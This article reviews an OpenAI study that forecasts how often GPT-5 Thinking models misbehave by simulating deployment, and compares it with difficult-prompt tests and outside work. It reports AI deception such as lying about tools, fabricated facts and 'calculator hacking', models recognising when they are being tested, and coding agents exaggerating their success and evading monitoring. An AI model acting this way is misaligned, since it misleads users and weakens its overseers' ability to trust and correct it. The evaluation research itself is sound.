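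The study covers about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. It tracks 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine concern misalignment, mostly forms of deception such as inventing the result of a web search. The researchers used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business customers, file attachments and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, so the ChatGPT forecasts don't cover them.

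### Difficult prompts and no change

One of the two rival forecasts came from Challenging Prompts, a set of real user prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI reports results on this set in its system cards. The prompts are very unrepresentative of ordinary use. GPT-5 produced hateful content in response to 11.7% of the relevant prompts, but in only 11.4 of every 100,000 ordinary replies, which is about a thousand times less often.

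Nobody knows the importance weights that would undo this distortion. The researchers instead looked at how the two rates had moved together in the past and fitted a line for each category:

$$\log q = \alpha \log x + \beta.$$

Here $x$ is the share of Challenging Prompts on which a model fails and $q$ is its failure rate in real use. Each line has two parameters fitted to only three earlier models, so one unusual release can distort the fit badly. For example, GPT-5.4 failed on none of the prompts about non-violent crime, and the line forecast 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 11.4.

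The other rival forecast is that each misbehaviour will stay as common as it was with the previous model. This takes no extra work and is hard to improve on when successive models are similar.

### Predicting the direction of change

Challenging Prompts exist for nine of the 20 categories, which gives 27 cases across three model changes. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell at least 1.5-fold. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation predicted the right direction in 84% of the cases with a change that large.

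The two methods disagreed in only five of the 13 cases, and the simulation was right in all five. Three of those were about extremism. No model had failed on any of the extremism prompts, so the difficult-prompt test predicted no change every time, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without the extremism cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the difficult-prompt test in 7 of 10. The lack of any failures on the extremism prompts is a real weakness, but perhaps only of that set of prompts rather than of difficult prompts in general.

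Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the one release the researchers forecast before seeing the outcome. The simulation got all four right, and Challenging Prompts got two. If small changes are included, the simulation got 20 of 27 right across all three releases, and Challenging Prompts got 16.

The researchers predicted whether a rate would rise or fall by comparing the simulated rates for the old and new models, so any error that affects both equally cancels out. For example, the simulation put the rates of harassment by GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 at about half the real rates, but correctly showed a fall from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2.

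### Predicting the rate

Forecasting the rate itself is harder, because nothing cancels. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in incidents per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | No-change forecast | Simulation | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
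| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation beat Challenging Prompts in 6 of the 9 categories where both gave a rate (p = 0.047). It beat the no-change forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). The score depends on how probable the observed number of incidents was under each forecast.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 over all three releases and a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale. Both figures are less impressive than they look, because a no-change forecast did about as well for GPT-5.4. The published rates for that model give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the no-change forecast, and both have a median error of about 1.5. Almost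 any sensible forecast will correlate with the outcome, because fabricated facts are many times more common than extremism with every model.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better in categories where rates changed at least 1.5-fold, beating the no-change forecast in 8 of 11. It won in 3 of the other 9. But selecting categories this way favors the simulation, because it keeps only those where the no-change forecast was wrong by a factor of at least 1.5. A developer also can't know before release which categories those will be.

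The best argument for the simulation is in the first row of the table, where lying about tools more than tripled and the simulation predicted the increase almost exactly. A forecast of no change can never warn of an increase. The last row gives the strongest reason not to rely on the simulation, because its results suggested that a misbehaviour was disappearing when it was about to triple.

The p-value of 0.047 also calls for caution. The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, and those did not convincingly beat Challenging Prompts (p = 0.13). They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. With these, p fell to 0.006. After seeing the outcomes, they found a mistake in the Challenging Prompts estimates, and correcting it raised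 p to 0.047. Williams and colleagues say readers should not treat this final result as confirmatory. It suggests ordinary conversations predict rates better than difficult prompts do, but results from one more release could easily change that conclusion.

### Where the 21-fold error came from

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it were searching. The behavior first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that their audit of simulated replies would have caught it before that release. For GPT-5.4, they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 21 times higher.

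A wrong forecast can have two causes. The simulation may not reproduce the conditions in which the model really works, or people may be having different conversations by the time it comes out. To separate the two, the researchers ran a third measurement after the release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to conversations that people had had with GPT-5.4 itself. Write $r_{\text{old}}$ for the simulated rate on the older GPT-5.2 conversations, $r_{\text{new}}$ for the simulated rate on the GPT-5.4 conversations, and $r$ for the real rate. Then

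$$\frac{r_{\text{old}}}{r} = \frac{r_{\text{old}}}{r_{\text{new}}} \times \frac{r_{\text{new}}}{r}.$$

The first factor on the right measures the effect of changing only the conversations, while the second measures the effect of changing only the conditions across comparable conversations and would be 1 in a perfect simulation. If the old conversations double the rate and the simulated conditions halve it, the two effects cancel and the forecast will be exactly right by luck.

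Most of the largest errors came from flaws in the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the simulation's software generated replies differently from ChatGPT's, and they say they have since fixed this. If they are right, the next forecasts should be noticeably better, which is easy to check.

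The small error from changed conversations offers limited reassurance, because people probably used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 for much the same things. Williams and colleagues caution that it is not evidence about a model with very different abilities. In a typical category, rates for a single model varied more from week to week than they changed from one model to the next, although OpenAI also adjusted the models' instructions during those weeks. The researchers now think that using only the most recent conversations would have been better.

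### Telling tests from real conversations

Almost all the text in replayed conversations comes from real users, which is another advantage over written scenarios. To see whether models notice the difference, Williams and colleagues collected transcripts of GPT-5.2 in traditional tests, real conversations and simulated conversations, then had separate copies of GPT-5.2 judge whether each transcript came from a test. The judges labelled 98.9% to 100% of traditional test transcripts as tests, depending on the kind of test, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. OpenAI reports 5.1% for simulated conversations. The judges could often recognise a traditional test from its format alone, for example when it asked for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations they mislabelled came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

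The researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for references to being tested or overseen. In alignment tests, the model reasoned about how someone might be checking or scoring it in 62% to 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% in real conversations. On this and every other measure, the rate in simulation was within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate.

Even if suspicion is low on average, it may be concentrated in the conversations where misbehaviour is more likely. According to a reply in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that has changed since the model last read it, trigger suspicion in both real and simulated use. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures also often lead to misbehaviour.

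Agents don't always behave better when they recognise a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how OpenAI's agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose shifted the results substantially, and telling it a false purpose shifted them substantially in the opposite direction. For these models, an unadjusted failure rate from the tests would overstate the risk in real use.

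### Simulated tools for coding agents

A chat reply needs little more than the conversation before it, but a coding agent may use hundreds of tools in one task, reading files, running programs and contacting servers. An evaluator can't restore all of these to their earlier state, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. The simulating model could consult the original transcript, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. A language model judge then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. The judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the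 time when the simulating model had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The team had refined the simulation over eight rounds against this same judge, strengthening the judge along the way, so a different judge might still detect a difference. The original transcript is also least useful when the new model approaches a task differently from the old one, which is when new kinds of misbehaviour seem most likely.

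When GPT-5.4 redid its own past tasks in this environment, it misbehaved at close to the real rates. For GPT-5.5, the simulation forecast more misbehaviour in most categories. The study checks only the first result against real use, so there is still no tested forecast for coding agents.

### Failures too rare to sample

A simulation of 1 million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing a failure that happens once in 10 million. In a service that sends a billion replies a day, that failure would happen about 100 times daily. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

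The search for unknown misbehaviour has a higher detection limit. After GPT-5.4's release, the audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in roughly 700,000 real conversations. Williams and colleagues calculate that this rules out any new kind more common than about 1 in 35,000, with 95% confidence. They assume the audit catches any kind that occurs at least ten times. The only evidence for this is that it caught calculator hacking, which was fairly common and which they already knew about.

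For rarer failures, the OpenAI researchers suggest oversampling risky conversations and then weighting the results to correct for it. This is also importance sampling, but it is applied to the conversations, whereas the work with unsafe copies of a model applied it to the replies. Suppose a failure has a true rate of 1 in 10 million, and a classifier flags 1 conversation in 1,000 as risky. The evaluator replays 500,000 flagged conversations and 500,000 others. If 90% of failures occur in flagged conversations, the test will contain about 45 failures, each with a weight of 0.002, and the estimate will be 0.9 in 10 million.

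That is a great improvement on seeing nothing, but to collect 500,000 flagged conversations, the evaluator has to run the classifier on 500 million. People would also have to weed out the grader's false alarms. If it wrongly labels 1 in 10,000 harmless replies as failures, the million replies will produce about 100 false alarms, against 45 real failures. The classifier also has to flag most of the failures. If it flags only half of them, the estimate drops to 0.5 in 10 million, and nothing in the results would show that any were missed. Checking unflagged conversations would do little to reveal the missed failures. By the $3/n$ bound, 500,000 of them without a failure rule out only rates above 6 in a million, which is 60 times the true overall rate. OpenAI's LASER tool, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out conversations worth evaluating, would help with the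 flagging.

Reweighting can't help with conversations that nobody has had yet. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when employees began using a model trained for very long tasks, it failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access while it built new tests and monitoring. The break-in at Hugging Face is another example, since no collection of ChatGPT conversations contains hundreds of agents recruiting one another on a message board. OpenAI therefore treats the method as an addition to hostile testing. Its *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) lists the method alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

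### Forecasts by outsiders

OpenAI designed this study, ran it on its own models and private data, and graded the results with its own model. No independent replication appears to have been published by early December 2026, and outsiders could not repeat the study exactly without recent conversations.

Outsiders can attempt something similar with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these with each new model. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, which is better than the 50% expected from guessing but a weak basis for choosing a model.

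The averages hide a large difference between kinds of misbehaviour. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found errors about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools. WildChat is mostly short chats, and in 3% of the conversations sampled, the user only says hello.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an auditing tool developed at Anthropic that puts models in invented high-stakes situations. The two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models. One explanation is that a model's conduct in ordinary chats reflects how it would behave under pressure. The other is that Petri's overall scores depend largely on everyday faults, such as making things up or complying too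 readily, in which case the agreement would be little evidence about high-stakes behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which is right. Separate scores for Petri's most serious failures might show which is, and the answer matters to anyone who wants to rank models with a hostile test.

Outsiders can also measure real use directly. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding-agent sessions, some from a public dataset and the rest from Transluce, the nonprofit research lab that published the study. Agents seriously exaggerated their success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. In ChatGPT, GPT-5.4 misrepresented its work in about 0.26% of replies. A session contains many replies, so the per-session and per-reply rates aren't comparable, but behavior that occurs in 2% of sessions is common enough to measure without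 trying to provoke it.

Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December 2026, reviewing internal alignment tests and many transcripts, under an agreement described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI isn't paying Transluce, but it approves the staff, decides on requests for further access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which often have the newest abilities and the least history to forecast from.
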